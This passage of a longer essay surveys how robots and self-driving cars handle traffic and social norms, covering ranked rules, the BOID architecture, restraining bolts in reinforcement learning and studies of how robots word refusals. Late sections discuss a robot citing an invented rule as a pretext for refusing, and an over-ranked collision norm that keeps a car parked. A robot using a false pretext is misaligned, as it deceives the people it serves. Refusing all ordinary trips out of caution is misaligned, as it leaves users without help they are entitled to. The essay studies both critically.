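The cars rolled through a junction only if traffic from every direction had to stop there, every road into it had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, the car was moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour, and it had detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. These conditions resemble the passenger's argument that the street is empty. In early 2022, after discussions with the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. It said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

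The software seems to have contained a rule with an exception that the law doesn't recognise. Nothing in this case shows that the cars were calculating the chance of a fine, but it still shows what is wrong with using a small p. Police rarely catch a particular driver rolling through a particular stop sign. But every car with the setting ran the same software, and Tesla had described the setting to its customers, so the chance that the regulator would find out was close to one. A manufacturer that multiplies the fine by the chance of catching one car on one trip greatly underestimates what the violation may cost.

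The recall also turned a cost for the company into a constraint on the cars. After the update, the cars could no longer make a rolling stop, even at an empty junction.

### Where rigid constraints fail

The hospital trip shows the main weakness of a constraint. The taxi refuses to turn even though the passenger may die, because nobody programmed an exception for emergencies. A designer can add exceptions, but only those that somebody has thought of.

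Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a taxi may not cross a solid line or block an ambulance. An ambulance comes up behind it on a narrow road, and the taxi can only get out of the way by crossing the line. Together the two constraints rule out every option, so the taxi needs some way to decide which one to break.

Another difficulty arises once a robot has broken a rule. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must keep ten metres from the vehicles in front of and behind it. If the vehicle behind comes closer, a second rule requires the car to slow down and leave more room in front. Logicians call this second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only after another rule has been broken. A system that treats the ten-metre rule as unbreakable has no instructions for what to do when the distance falls to eight metres.

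Several designs keep norms separate from ordinary practical considerations and still give the robot a way to handle conflicts, so these problems don't show that designers should let robots break rules in exchange for a fine.

### Ranked rules and the robot that will not steal

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. It has enough money for only one of them, but it is physically able to walk out with both. One of its rules forbids stealing:

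⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

G means "always", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The robot must never leave the shop while holding an object o that it hasn't bought. The ⟨o⟩ at the front makes each stolen object count as a separate violation. The robot's goal is written in the same form as this norm, as a second rule that requires it to leave with everything the person wants.

Each rule has a priority and a weight. The robot can trade rules of equal priority against each other by adding up their weighted violations, but no gain under a lower-priority rule can justify breaking a higher-priority one. The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

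If the two rules instead had equal priority, with a weight of 5 for each stolen object and 3 for each missing one, the robot would still buy one item and leave the other, because 3 is less than 5. If its designer raised the weight for a missing object to 6, it would buy one item and steal the other. If the rule against stealing had higher priority, the robot would leave a hundred items on the shelf to avoid a single theft.

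Ranking also handles both U-turns if a designer puts protecting life above traffic law and traffic law above saving time. The taxi then refuses the U-turn on the empty street, whatever the chance of detection, but makes a U-turn when a passenger's life depends on it. The designer doesn't need to list heart attacks, strokes and severe allergic reactions as separate exceptions, although the taxi still has to recognise that a life is in danger.

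The shopping robot works in an unusually simple world, where every action has only one possible result and the robot knows it. A strict ranking becomes much harder to use when the robot can only estimate its chance of breaking a rule.

### Obligations, intentions and desires

An older design ranks whole categories of reason instead of individual rules. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent with four components, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component consists of rules that add a conclusion when their conditions hold. The agent starts with what it observes and applies its belief rules until no more apply. It then applies a rule from the next component, returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences, and continues until nothing new follows. It cannot apply a rule whose conclusion contradicts what it has already concluded,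 so earlier components take priority in any conflict.

Four components can come in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues consider the six that put beliefs first, since an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. They call an agent "social" if its obligations come before its desires and "selfish" if its desires come first.

In one of their examples, an agent intends to go to a conference and would like a good hotel, but is obliged not to spend too much. It believes someone has already booked it an expensive flight. A social agent applies the obligation first, concludes it must take a cheap hotel, and can no longer apply its desire for a good one. A selfish agent applies the desire first and stays in the good hotel.

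For a robot with work to do, the position of intentions matters more than that of desires. Suppose a cleaning robot intends to mop a corridor, is obliged to fetch a nurse if a patient falls, and believes it can't do both at once. If a patient falls and the robot puts obligations before intentions, it concludes that it should fetch the nurse and therefore can't mop. If it puts intentions first, it concludes that it will mop and therefore can't fetch the nurse. Broersen and colleagues would call both robots social, because both put obligations before desires.

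They defend putting intentions first by arguing, much as Bratman did, that intentions exist to make behaviour stable. In their example, someone who intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit his mother goes to the cinema unless he reconsiders. That order lets an efficiency reason defeat a norm-based one, which is the opposite of what the sequence of four checks does. A designer who uses this architecture for a hospital robot should put obligations before intentions, or at least make the robot reconsider its intentions when a patient has fallen.

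Requests have no component of their own. If the household has a rule that the robot obeys its owner, the owner's request could create an obligation, while a passer-by's request might count only as a desire. How the designer classifies each person's requests would largely determine how often the robot refuses that person.

Broersen and colleagues also discuss a case from earlier work in which a refusal creates a new duty. Al has promised to do a task for Bob and an incompatible one for Chris, and must tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to tell him could ruin Al's reputation for reliability. If Al compares only the two tasks, he overlooks that risk. The fuller version of the architecture therefore works out several complete sets of consequences before it chooses one. Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype and worked through examples, but they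 left open how an agent should choose between the sets.

### Restraining bolts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, showed how an authority could impose rules on such a program. They named the method after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. The program learns from one set of features of the world, and the authority writes its rules in terms of another. A taxi might track routes and travel times, while the bolt tracks road signs. The bolt gives the program extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a rule.

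Rewarding compliance works badly for rules with conditions. If cars must stop when pedestrians are waiting at a crossing, a car at an empty crossing satisfies the rule automatically. As AIhub explains, an agent that earns a reward for this may prolong its journey to collect more of them instead of reaching its destination. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore penalised violations instead. With their change, the agent learns to maximise

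R′ = R − Σ rᵢVᵢ

where R is the reward for its task, Vᵢ is 1 whenever it violates norm i and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the penalty for that norm. The penalty doesn't depend on whether anyone detects the violation, only on whether the system's own description of the situation registers it.

Designers still had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced a method in which designers rank the norms instead, and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues several goals at once.) The agent's own task ranks below every norm. These "Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts" still use penalties, but set them high enough to have the same effect as ranked rules.

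Neufeld and colleagues prove that some way of behaving always respects the ranking, meaning that it keeps violations of the highest norm as low as possible, then, among the ways that do so, keeps violations of the next norm as low as possible, and so on. They also prove that an agent that behaves optimally under the calculated penalties will respect the ranking.

The guarantee covers only an agent that has learned the best possible behaviour, which an agent in training may not have done. It also applies to a discounted count of violations, in which later ones count for less. If each step reduces the weight by a tenth, two violations ten steps from now together count as about 0.7 of a violation today. An agent could therefore respect the ranking and still break a rule twice later to avoid breaking it once now.

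A test of the method used a small grid world where a merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. The highest-priority norm required the merchant to reach the market before sunset, and the next required it to avoid dangerous squares. The only way to the market led through a dangerous square. With only the danger norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed that square but avoided a second dangerous one, even though the route through it offered more resources.

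The algorithm set the penalty at 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering danger, so the lower-ranked norm has the larger penalty. This is probably because the merchant already earns rewards at the market and needs less pressure to go there. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to a norm's importance.

In another test, the designers banned cutting wood but allowed the merchant one load after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second once the permission had begun, and then obeyed the ban again. The system can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero, without retraining from scratch. An override could suspend one norm for one trip in the same way, if only authorised people can use it.

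Calculating the penalties for the merchant's two conflicting norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the merchant's world is far simpler than a street.

### The car that never leaves the garage

A strict ranking can also produce absurd behaviour when outcomes are uncertain. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) imagine a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, which the car can avoid by staying in the garage. No lower-ranked benefit can justify even a tiny increase in that risk, so the car ignores its user and stays parked.

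They loosen the ranking by rating each candidate behaviour from 0 to 1 on the task and on compliance with each norm, then adding up the weighted ratings. Compliance with the lower-ranked norm counts b times as much as the task, and compliance with the higher-ranked one b² times as much. Suppose a change in behaviour improves compliance with the lower norm by 0.2 and reduces compliance with the higher one by 0.01. If b is 10, the change adds 2 to the score and subtracts 1, so the score rises. If b is 100, it adds 20 and subtracts 100, so the score falls. The larger b is, the closer the system comes to a strict ranking.

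They tested this in the video game Pac-Man, where the player normally earns points by eating ghosts. One norm forbade eating them. With one of the two learning methods they tried, an unrestrained player ate 3.6 ghosts per game on average, while a player trained with the penalty ate about one every 200 games. The penalty lowered the average score from 1,498 to 839, although the player won slightly more often. As they raised the penalty, violations and scores both fell and then levelled off, so beyond a certain size the penalty had much the same effect as a constraint.

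They then added a higher-ranked norm that required the player to eat a ghost early in the game. With the same learning method, the player broke this norm in about 4 per cent of games and ate roughly one ghost per game, close to the minimum that the two norms together allow. With the other method, it won only 18 per cent of its games and broke the norm in about 40 per cent. How well a robot follows a given set of norms can therefore depend heavily on the learning method.

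In all these tests, the designers also told the system which situations it was in. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for many real problems. For example, a taxi that misses a road sign will not register a violation or subtract a penalty.

Loosening the ranking lets a large enough benefit outweigh a norm again, which brings back part of the problem with penalties. This is unavoidable for collisions, because driving always carries some risk. It is avoidable for an illegal U-turn, because the taxi can usually determine beforehand whether the turn is legal. A designer could therefore let the taxi weigh small accident risks against the value of a journey, but forbid it to break a traffic rule knowingly unless a higher-ranked norm, such as saving a life, requires it. The chance of being caught would not affect either decision.

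## How a robot should explain its refusal

Suppose a cleaning robot refuses to fetch a chair for a hospital visitor. It could say that its planner gave the errand a low score, or that it has to clean a treatment room for a patient who arrives at ten. Both statements may be true, but only the patient's appointment gives the visitor a reason to accept the refusal.

### Explanation and justification

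A robot explains a refusal by telling the requester why it decided to refuse, and justifies the refusal by saying why it was right. The low score explains the cleaning robot's refusal, and the patient's appointment justifies it.

An explanation of a robot's refusal doesn't always justify it. If a taxi misreads a sign and refuses a legal turn, it can explain the refusal but not justify it. If a taxi refuses an illegal turn only because its software predicts a fine, the law justifies the refusal, but the taxi didn't refuse out of respect for the law. If a robot attempts a task that turns out to be impossible, it has no decision to defend, so it only needs to give a record of its attempt, which Slavkovik and colleagues call an "account".

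People seem to respond better to justifications than to causal explanations. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips of robots in moral dilemmas, where acting and not acting could both violate a norm. Robots that justified their choice by a normative principle kept people's trust and received less blame. Correct causal explanations did not have this effect.

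*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports a similar result from three experiments with 3,596 participants in total. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had chosen wrongly. These people still blamed the robot for what it did, but credited it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general.

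Greater trust isn't always good, since a persuasive justification could restore trust in a robot that keeps deciding badly. The experiments also concern conflicts between norms. A robot that is merely busy has no comparable principle to cite, although it can say who its current task is for.

### What a stated reason implies

Hanson and colleagues give an example in which a robot has two reasons to refuse. Alice has forgotten her computer and asks a robot to bring her Bob's backpack, hoping to guess the password on his laptop. Helping her would be wrong, and the robot's arms are too weak to lift a backpack. If the robot mentions only its weak arms, it implies that a stronger robot would help her. If it says only that helping would be wrong, it implies that it can carry backpacks, and Alice may rely on that later for an innocent errand.

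Listeners tend to assume that the robot would have complied if not for the reason it gives, so that reason affects what they do next. Someone who hears "I can't lift it" may look for a stronger helper, and someone who hears "I'm busy" may come back later. Only "it would be wrong" suggests dropping the request. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) therefore suggests that a robot may do well to cite morality alongside inability, or instead of it, even when inability is the more immediate obstacle. A robot that cites only inability may seem to condone the request.

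A robot that seems to condone something wrong may also change what people think is acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2019) tested this online with 58 people in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*. Participants watched a video of a humanoid robot in a laboratory where one of the computers was running a colleague's experiment. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

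Half of the participants then saw a person tell the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether to knock over the one on the left or the one on the right. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". When everyone repeated the ratings, acceptance of knocking over a computer had risen more in the group that heard the robot ask which one to knock over. The difference between the groups was large, at about one standard deviation. It appeared both in what people thought the robot believed and in what they believed themselves.

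The robot had only asked for clarification and had not agreed to anything. Robots of the time typically asked as soon as they detected an ambiguity, before making any moral check. A robot should therefore check a request against its norms before it asks for details.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge an important gap in their experiment. No participant saw the person's request without the robot's question, so the ratings may have shifted because of the request itself or because participants heard the idea again. Jackson and Williams also don't know how long the shift lasts or whether it affects behaviour. Because the robot never refused, the result is only indirect evidence about refusals that cite inability.

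### Norms compared with inability

Hanson and colleagues asked people directly which reasons a robot should give. In their videos, a small Nao robot stands between two people, one of whom, Gabbie, is asleep. The other tells the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto her. Pushing was fairly hard for the robot, dropping was harder, and throwing was nearly impossible. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which changed how wrong the request was. The three actions and three versions of the cup gave nine requests.

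Each of 97 American participants saw three of these requests. After each one, they watched the robot refuse in four ways and chose the refusal they preferred. Every refusal began "I cannot do that". One stopped there, one added that the act would be wrong, one gave the robot's chance of failing, and one gave both reasons. The 291 choices were as follows:

| Reason in the preferred refusal | Empty cup | Water | Hot coffee | Total |
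|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm alone | 42 | 42 | 48 | 132 |
| Norm and capacity | 42 | 42 | 42 | 126 |
| Capacity alone | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| No reason | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

About 89 per cent of the choices included the norm. Neither the seriousness of the violation nor the difficulty of the action affected what people preferred. In each case, the statistical analysis favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by more than 7,000 to 1.

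Participants disagreed about whether the robot should also mention its capacity. Some who wanted the robot to cite only the norm said that how accurately it throws should have nothing to do with whether it throws liquid on people. Others wanted both reasons because the person might later ask the robot to throw something away, and should know that it can't throw accurately. A few thought the person wouldn't keep insisting if they knew the robot was unable to do it.

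The experiment has several limits:

- **Prior knowledge.** Participants had already read what the robot could do, so the capacity reason told them little. People who don't know the robot might value it more.
- **Severity.** Even the empty cup got an average wrongness rating of 4.7 out of 7, so the results may not apply to trivial or disputed norms.
- **Wording.** Hanson and colleagues note that the phrasing may have affected the choices. For the easiest action, the capacity reason was a 10 per cent chance of failure, which is a weak reason to refuse anything.
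- **Time.** People watching videos at home may want more detail than people in a hurry.

Each person also chose three times, so the 291 choices are not independent. For a busy robot, the most important limit is that the study compares norms with capacity, not with efficiency. The Nao had no other task, so we don't know whether people who preferred "it would be wrong" to "I might miss" would also prefer it to "I have to finish this room first".

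### Tone and alternatives

A robot also has to decide how firmly to refuse. In an experiment by Jackson and colleagues, a robot taught two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot to give a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replied with either a doubtful question or an open rebuke. When the harshness of the reply didn't match the seriousness of the request, the robot could seem too polite, too direct or too harsh, and people liked it less.

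Softening a refusal with hints seems to work badly. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, had 31 people make improper requests of a robot teammate, from getting a colleague's pay code to playing a harmless prank. The participants judged direct, formal refusals more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal ones such as "What a thing to say." Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, found the same pattern with 200 people online, some of whom called the indirect replies irritating or uncanny.

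These results probably apply only partly to refusals based on efficiency. A visitor who asks for a chair has done nothing wrong, so a rebuke would be inappropriate. But the robot should be direct, because a visitor could easily miss a hint that it is busy.

Offering an alternative may help too. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, present the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation for testing how robots refuse risky commands. To set it up, they asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate robots in ten written scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, participants read one of three responses and rated the robot from 1 to 7:

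| Response | Example | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe compliance | The robot lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | It says it is worried that someone could get hurt | 6.11 |
| Constructive refusal | It offers to bring a dolly instead | 6.20 |

Participants judged the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic. Trust differed little between the two kinds of refusal, but greatly between refusing and complying with something dangerous. No scenario included a plain "no", so the ratings can't show whether adding concern or an alternative makes any difference.

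In the simulation, a robot receives a series of commands from a simulated person, whose trust in it changes after each step. In simplified form:

T′ = (1 − λ)T + a·S − b·V + c·E

T is the current level of trust, and λ is the share of it that fades at each step. S is 1 after a safe outcome, V is 1 after a safety violation, and E is 1 when the robot explains a refusal; all three are otherwise 0. a, b and c are fixed amounts.

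Kuzmenko and Shvai compared two simple rules for refusing. Under the first, the robot refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold. Under the second, it also took the person's trust and mood into account, and chose between an empathic and a constructive refusal. Under both rules, the robot refused between 10 and 11 times per run, and about 26 per cent of risky commands led to harm. Average trust, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.26 under the first rule and 0.42 under the second. But this gain is weak evidence about people, because the formula used to calculate trust raises it after every explained refusal.

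In another test, the robot could not ask for clarification or propose an alternative. The share of risky commands that led to harm rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent, and the robot became much worse at telling which commands to refuse. This result too depends partly on an assumption, which is that each question in the simulation halves the robot's uncertainty. All the refusals in the benchmark concern risk. None occurs because the robot has other work to do, although "I can bring you a chair in ten minutes" has the same form as a constructive refusal.

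### Robots that put their own task first

Research on conflicts between a robot's goals and a person's is more relevant to the busy cleaning robot. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, note that these conflicts range from who moves first in a shared space to whose task has priority. They adapted strategies people use to resolve conflicts and tested them in two online studies, each with the robot in a different setting. The strategies could make a robot more effective at its task, and people accepted them if they suited the robot and the situation. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2022), in *It Will Not Take Long!*, studied how such strategies affect compliance, acceptance and trust over a longer period.

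In this research, the robot makes the request and the person decides whether to comply. A cleaning robot might ask someone to step aside, for example, and count as successful if the person moves. In an efficiency-based refusal, the robot declines a person's request. That person may go without help, rather than just lose the few seconds it takes to step aside. A strategy that works for a robot's requests may therefore fail for its refusals.

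Newer work raises doubts about how much an explanation can achieve. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) examines conflicts such as a robot coming too close to a person while doing a task. People trusted the robot more when they had more control over how to resolve the conflict, but its explanations had no significant effect on trust. This doesn't prove that explanations are useless, and standing too close is different from refusing to help. Still, a visitor may care more about being able to change the robot's decision than about hearing the reason for it.

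*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compares trust in a robot after it makes an error with trust after it deliberately gives up one thing to gain another. Such a trade-off resembles a refusal based on efficiency, but the paper does not compare it with a refusal based on norms.

No published experiment seems to compare norm-based and efficiency-based refusals directly. Such an experiment would need a request that a robot could truthfully refuse for either reason. Suppose a visitor asks a hospital robot to bring a chair from a treatment room. In one version, a hygiene rule forbids taking furniture out of the room. In another, there is no such rule, but the errand would make the robot late to prepare a room for a patient. In a third, the rule exists and the errand would also make the robot late. Participants would know which facts hold, and the robot's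 reply would be honest in every version.

The visitor should lose the same amount of time in each version, because people may otherwise react to the length of the wait rather than the reason for the refusal. In each version, half the participants should see the robot offer another chair later, and half should not. Otherwise, an efficiency-based refusal might do better only because it suggests that the robot will help later. The experimenters could measure trust and blame, and also whether people ask again, look for someone else, or try to overrule the robot.

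The experiment has six groups because each of the three versions is run with and without an offer. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups requires about 175 people in each group, or 1,050 in total. A further version could replace the visitor with the ward manager. She might resent an efficiency-based refusal more than a visitor would, because she can change the schedule that the robot would be putting ahead of her.

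### When both reasons hold

A robot with both normative and practical reasons to refuse a request can work out what to say by checking whether each kind alone would have been enough.

| Is the norm enough by itself? | Is efficiency enough by itself? | What the robot should cite |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The norm first, then efficiency if it helps the requester |
| Yes | No | The norm |
| No | Yes | Efficiency |
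| No | No, but the two together are | Both |

When a norm and efficiency would each be enough to justify refusing, the robot should give the norm first because it will still apply when the robot is free. Efficiency is worth mentioning too if it affects what the visitor can do instead. Suppose a visitor asks a busy robot for a chair from a treatment room, where a hygiene rule forbids removing chairs. The robot could say, "I'm not allowed to take chairs out of this room. I can bring you one from the store room in ten minutes." The rule doesn't cover chairs from the store room, but the visitor would still have to wait for one.

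The last row applies to weak norms. Suppose a hospital discourages moving furniture after nine in the evening. Neither this norm nor a short delay to its schedule would normally stop the robot from fetching a chair for a visitor who needs to sit down. But late in the evening, with a full schedule, the two reasons together may be enough to refuse. If the robot cites only the norm, the visitor will wrongly conclude that it never fetches chairs at night.

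The robot can cite both a normative and a practical reason only if it has checked for both. If it stops checking as soon as it finds that a request violates a norm, it doesn't know whether it was also too busy and shouldn't claim that it was.

### Using a norm as a pretext

Given the preference for norms that Hanson and colleagues found, a designer might be tempted to have robots cite a rule whenever they refuse. Suppose the cleaning robot is merely busy but says, "Hospital rules don't allow me to fetch chairs." If there is no such rule, the statement is false. If the rule exists but the robot ignores it whenever its schedule is empty, the statement is true but still deceives the visitor, who will think the robot refused because of the rule rather than because it was busy.

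The pretext does practical harm. A visitor who believes that a rule forbids the errand will probably give up, when knowing that the robot was busy would have let them wait ten minutes or ask the ward manager to change its priorities. It can also mislead people about who may overrule the refusal. And if people discover that one hygiene rule was only an excuse, they may take the next one less seriously.

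People often give a pretext when they refuse a request, which is one defence of letting robots do the same. An employee who says "I'm not allowed to" may just want to spare a customer's feelings. But Mott and colleagues suggest that people may expect robots to avoid white lies, and a real reason such as "I have to finish this room first" is unlikely to hurt a visitor's feelings. If the real reason is confidential, such as another patient's emergency, the robot can say that it has an urgent task it can't discuss. Unlike a pretext, this doesn't give the visitor a false belief.

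An excuse may also fail to convince. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a human or a robot offered people a cookie together with two dollars. When this generous offer came without a sufficient explanation, people imagined hidden risks or bad intentions, whether it came from the human or the robot. The explanation used was that the one making the offer had eaten cookies with friends, which is implausible for a robot. Although the experiments studied offers rather than refusals, an excuse that doesn't fit a robot could plausibly arouse the same suspicion.

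A robot can also give a pretext that nobody intended if one part of its software decides and another composes the reason. In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) gave GPT-4, a now outdated language model, eight scenarios in which someone asks a robot to violate a norm. The model had to rank five replies and never placed compliance among its top three. The reasons it favoured differed from those people gave, yet people tended to rate its replies as appropriate. The study didn't test whether a stated reason was the one behind a decision, but it suggests that a reason can satisfy listeners even if they would have given a different one. It is safer for the robot to compose its reply from the record of the check that the request failed.

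Courts can detect a pretext by comparing how similar cases were treated, and the same method would work for robots. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a company said it had refused to rehire a Black mechanic because he had taken part in an unlawful protest against it. The US Supreme Court held that he must have a chance to show this was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done comparable things. To test the cleaning robot, an inspector can make the same request when its schedule is full and again when its schedule is empty, with the rule in force both times. If the robot refuses only when it is busy, the rule was not its reason.
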